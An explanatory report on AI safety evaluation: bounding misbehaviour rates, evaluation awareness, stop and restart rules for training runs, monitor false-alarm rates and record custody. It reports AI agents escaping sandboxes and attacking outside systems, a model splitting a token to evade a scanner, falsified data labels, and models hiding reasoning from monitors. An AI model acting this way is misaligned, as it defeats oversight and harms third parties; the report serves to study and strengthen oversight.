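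OpenAI came closer than most to stating what its experiment could not show. It replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and an automated monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour. The monitor raised no flags at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. That result gives an upper bound of about 55 such actions per million tasks, assuming the monitor catches every case. If it caught only half, the bound would double to about 110. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the figure is weak evidence about public use.

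#### When runs depend on one another

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 tasks attempted ten times each, and the model always does the same thing on a given task. The team then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Most models fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction in which *n* runs, in groups of *m*, count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent runs, where *r* measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *r* = 0.5, 300 runs in groups of ten count as about 55 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 5%.

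Runs can also affect one another directly, as in AISI's July evaluation, where later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Statistical corrections can't repair this without a record of which runs influenced which. For ordinary benchmarks, AI 800-3, a report by the US standards institute NIST, gives a method for handling repeated questions. It uses a statistical model that separates the difficulty of individual questions from the ability of the language model, and applies it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. This helps to estimate how a language model would do on further questions of the same kind, but not on questions of another kind.

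Two tests of Astra show that a bound calculated in one setting may not hold in another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI planted vulnerable services, or honeypots, beside very difficult cyber tasks to see whether models would attack them in order to cheat. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK's AISI put Astra in a different simulation, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. There, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 in 500. A bound calculated from OpenAI's honeypot test would not have predicted the 12%, however many runs the test contained.

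#### When the model recognises the test

Even independent runs on the right tasks may overstate how well a model behaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced that behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, also reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with RL.

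In 50.6% of Apollo's samples, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. If the same happened in 300 clean runs, a cautious team could discard the runs that mentioned evaluation, leaving about 148 and doubling the upper bound to 2%. But this correction assumes that a model always mentions its suspicion in its reasoning. If it recognised the test every time and mentioned it half the time, the remaining runs would be no more informative than the discarded ones, and the clean record would set no useful limit on what the model does in ordinary use.

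OpenAI tried a similar correction in its replay of staff tasks by setting aside every case in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the cases where a model mentioned testing do not alone explain the improvement. But silence about testing is weaker evidence that a model is unaware of it for Astra than for older models, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

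A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can also make bad behaviour less alarming, as in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The list should therefore rule out both reassuring and worrying claims about real behaviour. Otherwise, a developer could use evaluation awareness to dismiss worrying results while accepting reassuring ones.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

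Careful experiments need such lists too, because people are more likely to rely on their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners carry out the steps used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance and obtained approval from an institutional review board.

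The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Nobody showed them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. Because so few finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also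 got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

A reader in a hurry could quote the trial as proof that language models are useless to a would-be attacker, or that they increase success by 42%. It supports neither claim, nor several others:

- *Language models do not help novices in the laboratory.* The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.
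- *Language models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed.* The interval includes a reduction in success as well as a large increase, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.
- *A novice with a language model could, or could not, make a dangerous virus alone.* The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join them into one complete project.
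- *People who are good at using language models would gain no more than these participants did.* Everyone had four hours of training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.
- *Models newer than mid-2025 give as little help.* GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial contains no evidence about any later model.

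Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. They could have listed most of the limits before the first participant arrived, since they follow from the design. The lack of statistical power was harder to foresee, because the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to finish.

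A list can handle this with a conditional entry. The researchers could have written that if fewer than 10% of the internet group completed the sequence, they would not treat a similar rate in the other group as evidence that language models had no effect. A team should be able to add limits after the run but not delete any.

These distinctions could affect a safety decision. Partly as a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. If a developer relaxed a 2026 model's safeguards because of Hong and colleagues' result, it would be relying on the last claim in the list.

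### What GPT-6 Astra's testers could not conclude

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause.

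Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, these low rates were not substantial evidence that the model was either aligned or misaligned. OpenAI included this conclusion in the body of the system card but left it out of the overview, which does mention that evaluation awareness limits the results. Someone who reads only the overview therefore reads that Astra is better aligned, but not that Apollo didn't consider its own results substantial evidence either way.

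Apollo Research had been stricter with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Scheming research*, Apollo's web page listing its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model in February 2026. According to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Declining to report a result prevents overstatement more reliably than a caveat does, but it leaves the public with less information. If the test has produced anything useful, a report with a clear list of limits is therefore usually better.

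AISI looked at whether people could monitor Astra. It found that the model can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, and can control what it writes. Both abilities could help it evade a monitor. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how well people can monitor it overall. It had not been able to complete tests of Astra working as an agent. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its score.

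AISI was similarly careful about the simulated attacks. It often saw Astra consider whether its surroundings were simulated, but did not know how much this affected the model's behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real targets. AISI also tested only a few kinds of misbehaviour. The title of UK AISI's post, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", includes the most important limit, so a journalist who copies only the headline will still report that the attacks were simulated.

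### The limits of an automated researcher

Developers also sometimes state clear limits on their own studies. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude worked as an alignment researcher. Claude read the literature, devised methods and trained other models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. The methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

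Anthropic acknowledged that these kinds of misbehaviour were narrower than those in its products, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new. Its tests were only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. It checked only a fixed set of abilities for damage, so a method that passed might have harmed other abilities. It also did not try extensive RL on other tasks afterwards, which might undo the improvement.

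This is a good list because another researcher can use each entry to decide what to test next. Time, access and the model's awareness of being tested were the main limits on Astra's outside testers. Anthropic had ample access to its own models, so its limits concern what the benchmarks measured. Its announcement does not mention evaluation awareness. The omission may matter little for the small models used in most of the experiments, but it is notable for the part of the study that used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8.

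The study also compared Claude with six experienced human researchers. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, and the researchers closed 20%. But in one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts and learned from the results, while the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human method. Anthropic writes that it regards this "less as a direct comparison" than as support for having Claude find methods that people then refine, but the first chart still shows 85% beside 20%. If Anthropic had listed "Claude is a better alignment researcher than people" as an unsupported claim before the study, someone would have had a reason to question the chart.

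### Reporting standards

Most existing tools for stating limits are used after the result is known. Researchers usually write a paper's limitations section after they know what they found. Developers write a model card or system card to accompany a release. These cards can list unsuitable uses, but the developer decides which limits to mention and how prominently.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out a more demanding standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting, and is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report. Reading it while designing the test could also help them record details they would otherwise lose, although this is different from committing to limits in advance.

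*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. All three reports came out before the standard, so the comparison can serve as a baseline but can't show whether STREAM changes what developers write. METR (2025) notes that its staff contributed to STREAM and to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. AEF-1 addresses a different source of overstatement, since an evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish. METR, for example, needed permission from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

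In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft guidance, AI 800-2. Under the draft, evaluators should define clear objectives and select benchmarks that meet them. This is the natural point to list the claims the experiment will not support, because a team that has stated what it wants to learn can also identify what falls outside those objectives. The guidance is voluntary, and because it concerns automated benchmarks, it would not cover everything in a test of agents or a trial with human participants.

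NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes from its scope interpreting results and testing agents and safeguards. These topics may belong in a separate document, but an evaluator could follow every practice in this one and still draw a conclusion that the test does not support.

#### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

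Whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is called *construct validity*. For example, a test of biological knowledge may be a poor measure of whether someone can do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose language models that scored well on biology benchmarks, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

OpenAI found several faults of this kind in Astra's tests. In one, the model had to pick out a protein that binds to a target from five candidates, without being told how many were correct. Some earlier checkpoints inferred the number from a software label containing "single_true". In a cyber test, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given but used a different one it had memorised in training, so its perfect score may partly reflect memory. On a third test, about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when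 OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes, so whether it exceeded the expert standard of 80% depended on how refusals were scored.

A review of construct validity can expose such faults, but a review after the run comes too late to limit the claims in the first announcement. Reviewers could ask the team for the main doubts before the run. For the laboratory test, the team could have listed "Astra knows less than experts" as a claim that the unadjusted score would not support.

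### Whether such lists restrain later claims

No published standard found so far requires researchers to write a dated list, before a run, of the claims the experiment cannot support, and no study found so far tests whether such lists make later claims more accurate. The nearest evidence is on preregistration. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects, but preregistration mostly commits researchers to an analysis and does not stop a press office from describing an honest result too broadly.

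Lists alone may not help, because readers may never reach them. OpenAI published Apollo's and AISI's limits but still opened its system card with broad claims about alignment. Someone outside the team should therefore check every public statement against the list before publication, including the abstract, the charts and the press release. The developer should also publish the dated list beside the main result so that outsiders can do the same.

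A developer or funder could test at low cost whether listing in advance what an experiment cannot show reduces overstated claims. It could randomly choose which approved experiments require a list, then ask readers who don't know which ones had it to count the reported claims that go beyond each experiment's design. The test's own list would need to state that a drop in overstatements would not show that decision-makers had drawn better conclusions, unless the test also measured what they understood.

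## Conditions that stop a run, and conditions for restarting it

A *stop condition* is an event or measurement, named before the run, that ends or pauses it, such as the agent attacking an outsider's server. A plan needs stop conditions even if it fixes the number of attempts and limits what the team may claim afterwards, because without them staff have to decide under pressure whether an odd event is serious. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make that decision a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they let an evaluation continue despite an alert. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

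A stop can end one task, pause one run or halt a whole class of work. Developers wrote most of the published rules for these stops after the July incidents.

### Ending one task

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the tool carries it out, ends the task and then alerts a person, who can no longer save the task. This order makes sense because a run usually contains many tasks and a false alarm wastes only one attempt.

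Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run a similar monitor and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Scanning a network may be assigned in one test and a violation in another, so a monitor without the scope can't reliably identify violations.

The plan should also specify how to count the tasks the monitor ends. These will tend to be the model's most aggressive attempts, so leaving them out will make the model look better behaved than it is.

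In RL, ending a task can also affect what the model learns. If the model loses its reward whenever the classifier detects an escape, training may favour escapes that the classifier doesn't detect. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid this, but does not explain how. One way would be to discard the interrupted attempt so that it doesn't affect the reward. By contrast, The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to hack their environments. A penalty discourages the attempts that the grader detects. A developer that uses one should also keep a separate monitor whose results never affect the reward.

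OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different kind of stop, used for an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. A scanner had blocked the model after detecting an access token, a secret code that grants entry to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the whole. Each step could pass as acceptable, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the entire session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

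Letting the operator overrule the monitor would be a poor rule for a dangerous evaluation, because the operator wants the run to finish and may know little about security. Letting the user overrule it is reasonable when an employee has an agent do ordinary work.

### Pausing one run

Under OpenAI's rule for runs, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams' pagers. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes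 that the alert is false.

Under this rule, staff have to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. It covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a rule that staff are "expected" to follow can fail if they are asleep or reluctant. The September guidelines therefore add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, though this doesn't help if an engineer acknowledges the alert and then hesitates.

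The two intervals can add up to an hour, which would have been short enough in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it tested the system, and a new kind of attack might be harder to spot.

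An hour is too long for some other failures. The long-horizon model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post its work publicly on GitHub, although it had been told to post only to Slack. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded reached 15 outside systems in about an hour. If one action can do lasting harm, the developer needs a control that blocks the action itself.

#### The failed stop of 20 September

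A real incident tested OpenAI's procedure on 20 September 2026. A research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

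The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports that the automatic shutdown failed. If the alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule required a pause about two hours sooner.

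A developer can find this kind of fault before a real emergency by staging a harmless violation at an unannounced time and measuring how long the model keeps producing output. The approval for a high-risk run could require a recent test like this, just as it requires a fresh check of the sandbox.

#### What a fast shutdown leaves running

In November, OpenAI introduced a more reliable way to stop a run. Control Room, the service that ties each agent job to an approved safety case, can also end the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the decision to stop. The delay arises because the system briefly stores permissions instead of looking them up each time. Raj explains that OpenAI put the control in the software that generates the model's output because researchers' own code varies and changes too often to rely on.

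A researcher or a monitoring system can trigger a stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but speeding up detection and review, which may take an hour, could save far more time. A more serious limit is that Control Room stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process around the model may keep running. A program the model has already launched could therefore continue. To stop a run fully, staff would also need to end such programs, cut the network connection and cancel any credentials the model had obtained.

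### When most alerts are false

Violations of scope are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alerts. If 100 of 100,000 runs violate their scope, a monitor that catches 99% of violations will flag 99 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 runs, it will raise 999 false alerts. About 9% of its alerts (99 of 1,098) will be real.

Over a 30-day month, these alerts would arrive every 39 minutes on average, day and night. If each took the full 30 minutes to investigate, one team would do little else. Of these alerts, 91% would be false alarms. A rate that high may help explain why Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

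The 30-minute rule also pauses innocent runs, because staff can't always prove an alert false in time. If they cleared 90% of the false alerts within the deadline, the rule would pause about 100 innocent runs along with the 99 real violations, and if they cleared only half, it would pause about 500. Researchers whose work was repeatedly interrupted by false alerts would soon ask for a longer deadline or a less sensitive monitor.

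Developers can improve the odds by making the monitor more precise or by having a second one check each alert. The second monitor in the table confirms 95% of real violations and 5% of false alerts.

| Monitoring | Real violations flagged | Innocent runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 1% false alarms | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| One monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
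| First monitor above, then a second check | 94 | 50 | 65% |

The second check makes the 30-minute rule workable, with about five alerts a day, but it misses five more violations. The example assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same odd but harmless behaviour, the second will remove fewer false alerts.

The longer a run, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 would flag about 18% of harmless 2,000-action runs (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Some of the runs in the summer's incidents were about that long.

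Sealing the environment can prevent escapes and make alerts more reliable. If a run needs the live internet, its monitor has to distinguish harmful connections from ordinary ones. In a sealed environment, any connection to an outside address is a violation, so the developer can stop the run automatically when one occurs and have people investigate ambiguous alerts.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output takes roughly 20% as much computing power as generating it. The figure varies widely between workloads. A monitor that uses less computing power might still be a worse choice if it raises more false alerts, because idle runs and tired staff cost money.

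CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the system works. Developers could publish three figures without helping an attacker much: the number of priority alerts, the share that proved real and the median time to a pause.

### Halting a whole class of work

Some problems affect many runs at once. For example, OpenAI halted agent workloads after the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own.

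These halts followed an attack or new evidence of dangerous ability. OpenAI's September guidelines include an earlier trigger, according to Wallstreetcn. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new software vulnerability, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run, even if no model has misbehaved. To act quickly, a developer has to know which runs rely on the same argument, and Control Room's records should help with this.

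OpenAI's older trigger depends on a model's capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outside experts thought the models behind the July attack might have reached that level. If so, OpenAI's policy required a pause in July.

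The experts had a reasonable case, since the July agents broke out of a sandbox and into another company's systems. But the framework's definition refers to novel attacks on well-defended targets, so someone has to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended and how much of the attack was novel. At OpenAI, management makes that decision, overseen by a board committee.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not involved in the attack. Some Astra training and evaluations met the stricter requirements and continued. Unless such a policy specifies which work must stop, a developer can claim to follow it whether it halts work or only slows part of it.

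### Stopping rules from clinical trials

The developers' rules above concern harm, but a team may also want to stop a run because the result already looks good. Clinical trials have long had separate rules for the two cases.

Many large clinical trials have an independent monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. The committee sees the results for each treatment group as they come in, while the researchers and patients usually do not know who is receiving which treatment. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the organisation running the trial normally makes the final decision.

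The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested whether drugs that doctors were already prescribing to calm irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. In 1989, investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs early because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. Both drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, so a committee that looked only at that measure would have let the trial continue.

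#### Looking at the result five times

Researchers who see interim results are also tempted to stop when chance favours the treatment. If the treatment has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first result that passes that level, raises the chance to about 14%.

Each look at the data increases the risk of a false positive. Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Five looks at one experiment add less risk because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. For example, an experiment that showed no effect after 800 patients can't easily show a large one after 1,000.

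Trial statisticians keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by setting a stricter standard for each look. Pocock's method uses a significance level of about 1.6% at each of five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first look and uses a level of about 4% at the last. Many researchers prefer the O'Brien–Fleming method because it discourages stopping on a small amount of data and makes the final test only slightly stricter if the trial runs to its end.

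An AI team could use either method to compare a new safeguard with an old one. But it could often just finish the planned attempts, which may take days, whereas a clinical trial can take years. Clinical trials also stop early for success because it would be wrong to withhold a treatment that works, and that reason applies to few AI experiments.

#### A lower bar for harm

Stopping for harm needs less evidence than stopping for success. Stopping a safe run by mistake loses time and computing power, but stopping early on a lucky score may lead a developer to rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. One confirmed escape should therefore stop a run at once, without a significance test. A run should also stop if its tasks turn out to be impossible, because impossible tasks make misbehaviour more likely.

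Stopping a run when harm occurs can still distort the result. Suppose a model escapes in 1% of attempts, and a team tests it until its first escape. The team estimates the escape rate by dividing one by the number of attempts, which gives 100% if the model escapes on the first attempt and 5% if it escapes on the twentieth. Over many such runs, the estimates would average about 4.7%, more than four times the true rate. The team should report that the run ended at the first escape, give the number of attempts before it, and make no claim about the exact rate.

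A developer could also separate roles as clinical trials do. The people watching for harm need to see the transcripts during the run, but they don't need to tell the researchers the interim score. The committee is too slow to stop an agent, because its members may meet only every few months. It would be better suited to deciding whether work can restart, when a few days' delay does much less harm.

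### Restarting after a pause

#### Replaying past failures

OpenAI paused employees' access to its long-horizon model after the failures with the token and GitHub. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built the session monitor. It then replayed a small number of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the following weeks.

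Replaying the failure that caused a stop is a sensible minimum condition for restarting. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model may behave differently in a replay by chance, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. A team also needs to set some failures aside while it develops the safeguards. Otherwise it may tune the safeguards to the cases it later uses to test them.

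An independent reviewer should also check the severity ratings. In one case that OpenAI classed as low severity, the model tried, without good reason, to log in to other employees' machines and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it could, which failed only because it timed out. A reviewer who judged what the model attempted, rather than the damage it did, might have rated both cases as more serious.

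#### OpenAI's training pauses

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The largest planned RL run was still on hold at the time of the announcement. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting that run, and was using smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

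Starting small limits the damage if something goes wrong. But problems may appear only after much more training, so a small run without problems is weak evidence about the later stages of a large one. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. A better condition would name the tests, the highest acceptable rate of misbehaviour, and the points during the large run when staff must check again.

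After the September breach, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Before restarting, OpenAI blocked the DNS route in two independent places and worked on the automatic shutdown. It also had teams of AI agents attack copies of its research environment. The agents found ways to escape virtual machines, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses. It then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes more effort.

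Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is some evidence that the environment had become safer, although the agents may also have run out of attacks to try. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that today's models miss. It plans to include such attacks in the evaluations it uses to decide whether a new training run may continue, which will test the environment again as models improve.

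OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. After a stop, an RL team can continue from the latest checkpoint, return to an earlier one or abandon the model. Continuing keeps whatever the model learned during the failure. In February, Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, undoing three days of training. A developer can do this only if it saves checkpoints often enough and knows roughly when the bad behaviour began.

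#### Anthropic's staged resumption

Anthropic restarted different kinds of work under different conditions. Its internal cyber evaluations resumed with the new classifier running and stronger isolation for the riskiest sandboxes. Evaluations by outside organisations resumed under the new practices for partners. Most RL also resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until they could be manually reviewed, and others until Anthropic deployed an updated classifier.

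Restarting in stages lets low-risk work continue without relaxing the conditions for dangerous work. Unlike a single restart date, it also shows which safeguard each part of the work still needs. Anthropic had used a similar approach in the spring, when it required each team it had moved to security work to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual projects. Anthropic's account does not list the criteria.

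### Who decides that the problem is fixed

In all these cases, the developer wrote the restart conditions and decided whether it had met them. It was also losing time to competitors, which gave it a reason to find the evidence sufficient. InfoCom reports that OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its pause and said it was unsure whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

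In August, OpenAI was slowing its training, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions could have been right, since the companies' models and safeguards differed, but outsiders had to rely largely on each company's own account.

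Developers can fairly object to an outside committee deciding when a run restarts. They understand their own systems best, and the committee could take weeks to learn enough to judge a repair. They also paused work at real expense when nobody outside could make them. A company may hesitate to announce a pause if it expects to lose control of the restart.

Still, OpenAI's September restart shows why someone outside the company should check its fixes. In a review earlier in the year, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Three weeks after training resumed, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards,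 but that they had not verified the fixes. Confirming such repairs is especially important when a company relies on monitoring to justify a restart.

For an ordinary run, it would be enough to write the restart conditions into the original approval and name someone other than the operator to judge whether they have been met. When a developer halts a whole class of work, it could use an independent committee, as clinical trials do. Outsiders would test the repairs and publish a recommendation, and leaders who rejected it would have to explain why. METR's reviewers spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the July attack, so a check of a few specific repairs could fit into an 11-day pause.

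Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common capability thresholds, and want the conditions for passing the first one to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They favour basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. If each developer measured its own model and judged its own safeguards, a company that wanted to restart a run would still decide for itself whether it could, even under a common threshold.

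## Who holds the outputs and who may see them

Staff deciding whether to restart a stopped run need a record of what happened in it, and so does anyone who later doubts the result. *Custody* is responsibility for storing that record, controlling who reads it and proving that nobody has altered it. If only the team that ran the experiment holds the record, everyone else has to trust that the team hasn't lost or changed any of it.

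The arrangement in this table is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Output | Who holds it | How long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | A custodian outside the research team | At least two years, and longer if an incident or a published claim depends on them | The team, its reviewers, monitoring staff and auditors |
| Tool and network logs | Security staff, on systems the model can't reach | As long as the transcripts | Security staff, investigators and auditors |
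| Scores and grading notes | The research team, with a copy for the custodian | As long as anyone relies on the result | The public, in most cases |
| Dangerous content | A named specialist, in a separate encrypted store | Until graders have checked it, unless an investigation needs it | Only the people who grade or investigate it |
| New model weights | The team that protects the developer's other weights | Until any planned replication is finished, if the model learned to misbehave | Named operators, who may run the model but not copy it |

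Network logs need a separate holder because they are a check on the transcript. The transcript records the model's tool calls, and the network log records the traffic that left the machine. When an outside company hosts the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic, each company might hold only one of the two records. Their contract should specify who keeps each record and who may read it.

Keeping transcripts of routine tests for two years allows for problems that are discovered months later. Anthropic took until August to find the attack that one of its models had carried out in January, and a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would no longer have had the ones from January.

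### Making records hard to alter

Files in write-once storage can't be changed or deleted before a date fixed in advance. On the strictest settings of some commercial services, even an administrator can't shorten that period. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines suggest this kind of storage for agents' transcripts, so that investigators can rely on them and nobody edits them by accident. It should also make it harder for agents to hide what they did. The guidelines concern RL training, so a developer could follow them and still keep editable records of its evaluations.

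A chain of hashes lets someone check whether a record has changed, wherever the developer stores it. The method uses the same kind of function as a hash of model weights:

1. The logging software writes the first record and calculates its hash, H₁.
2. It joins H₁ to the text of the second record and hashes the two together, which gives H₂.
3. It joins H₂ to the third record, and continues in the same way, so that each hash depends on every earlier record.
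4. Every hour, it sends the newest hash to someone the developer doesn't control, such as an auditor.

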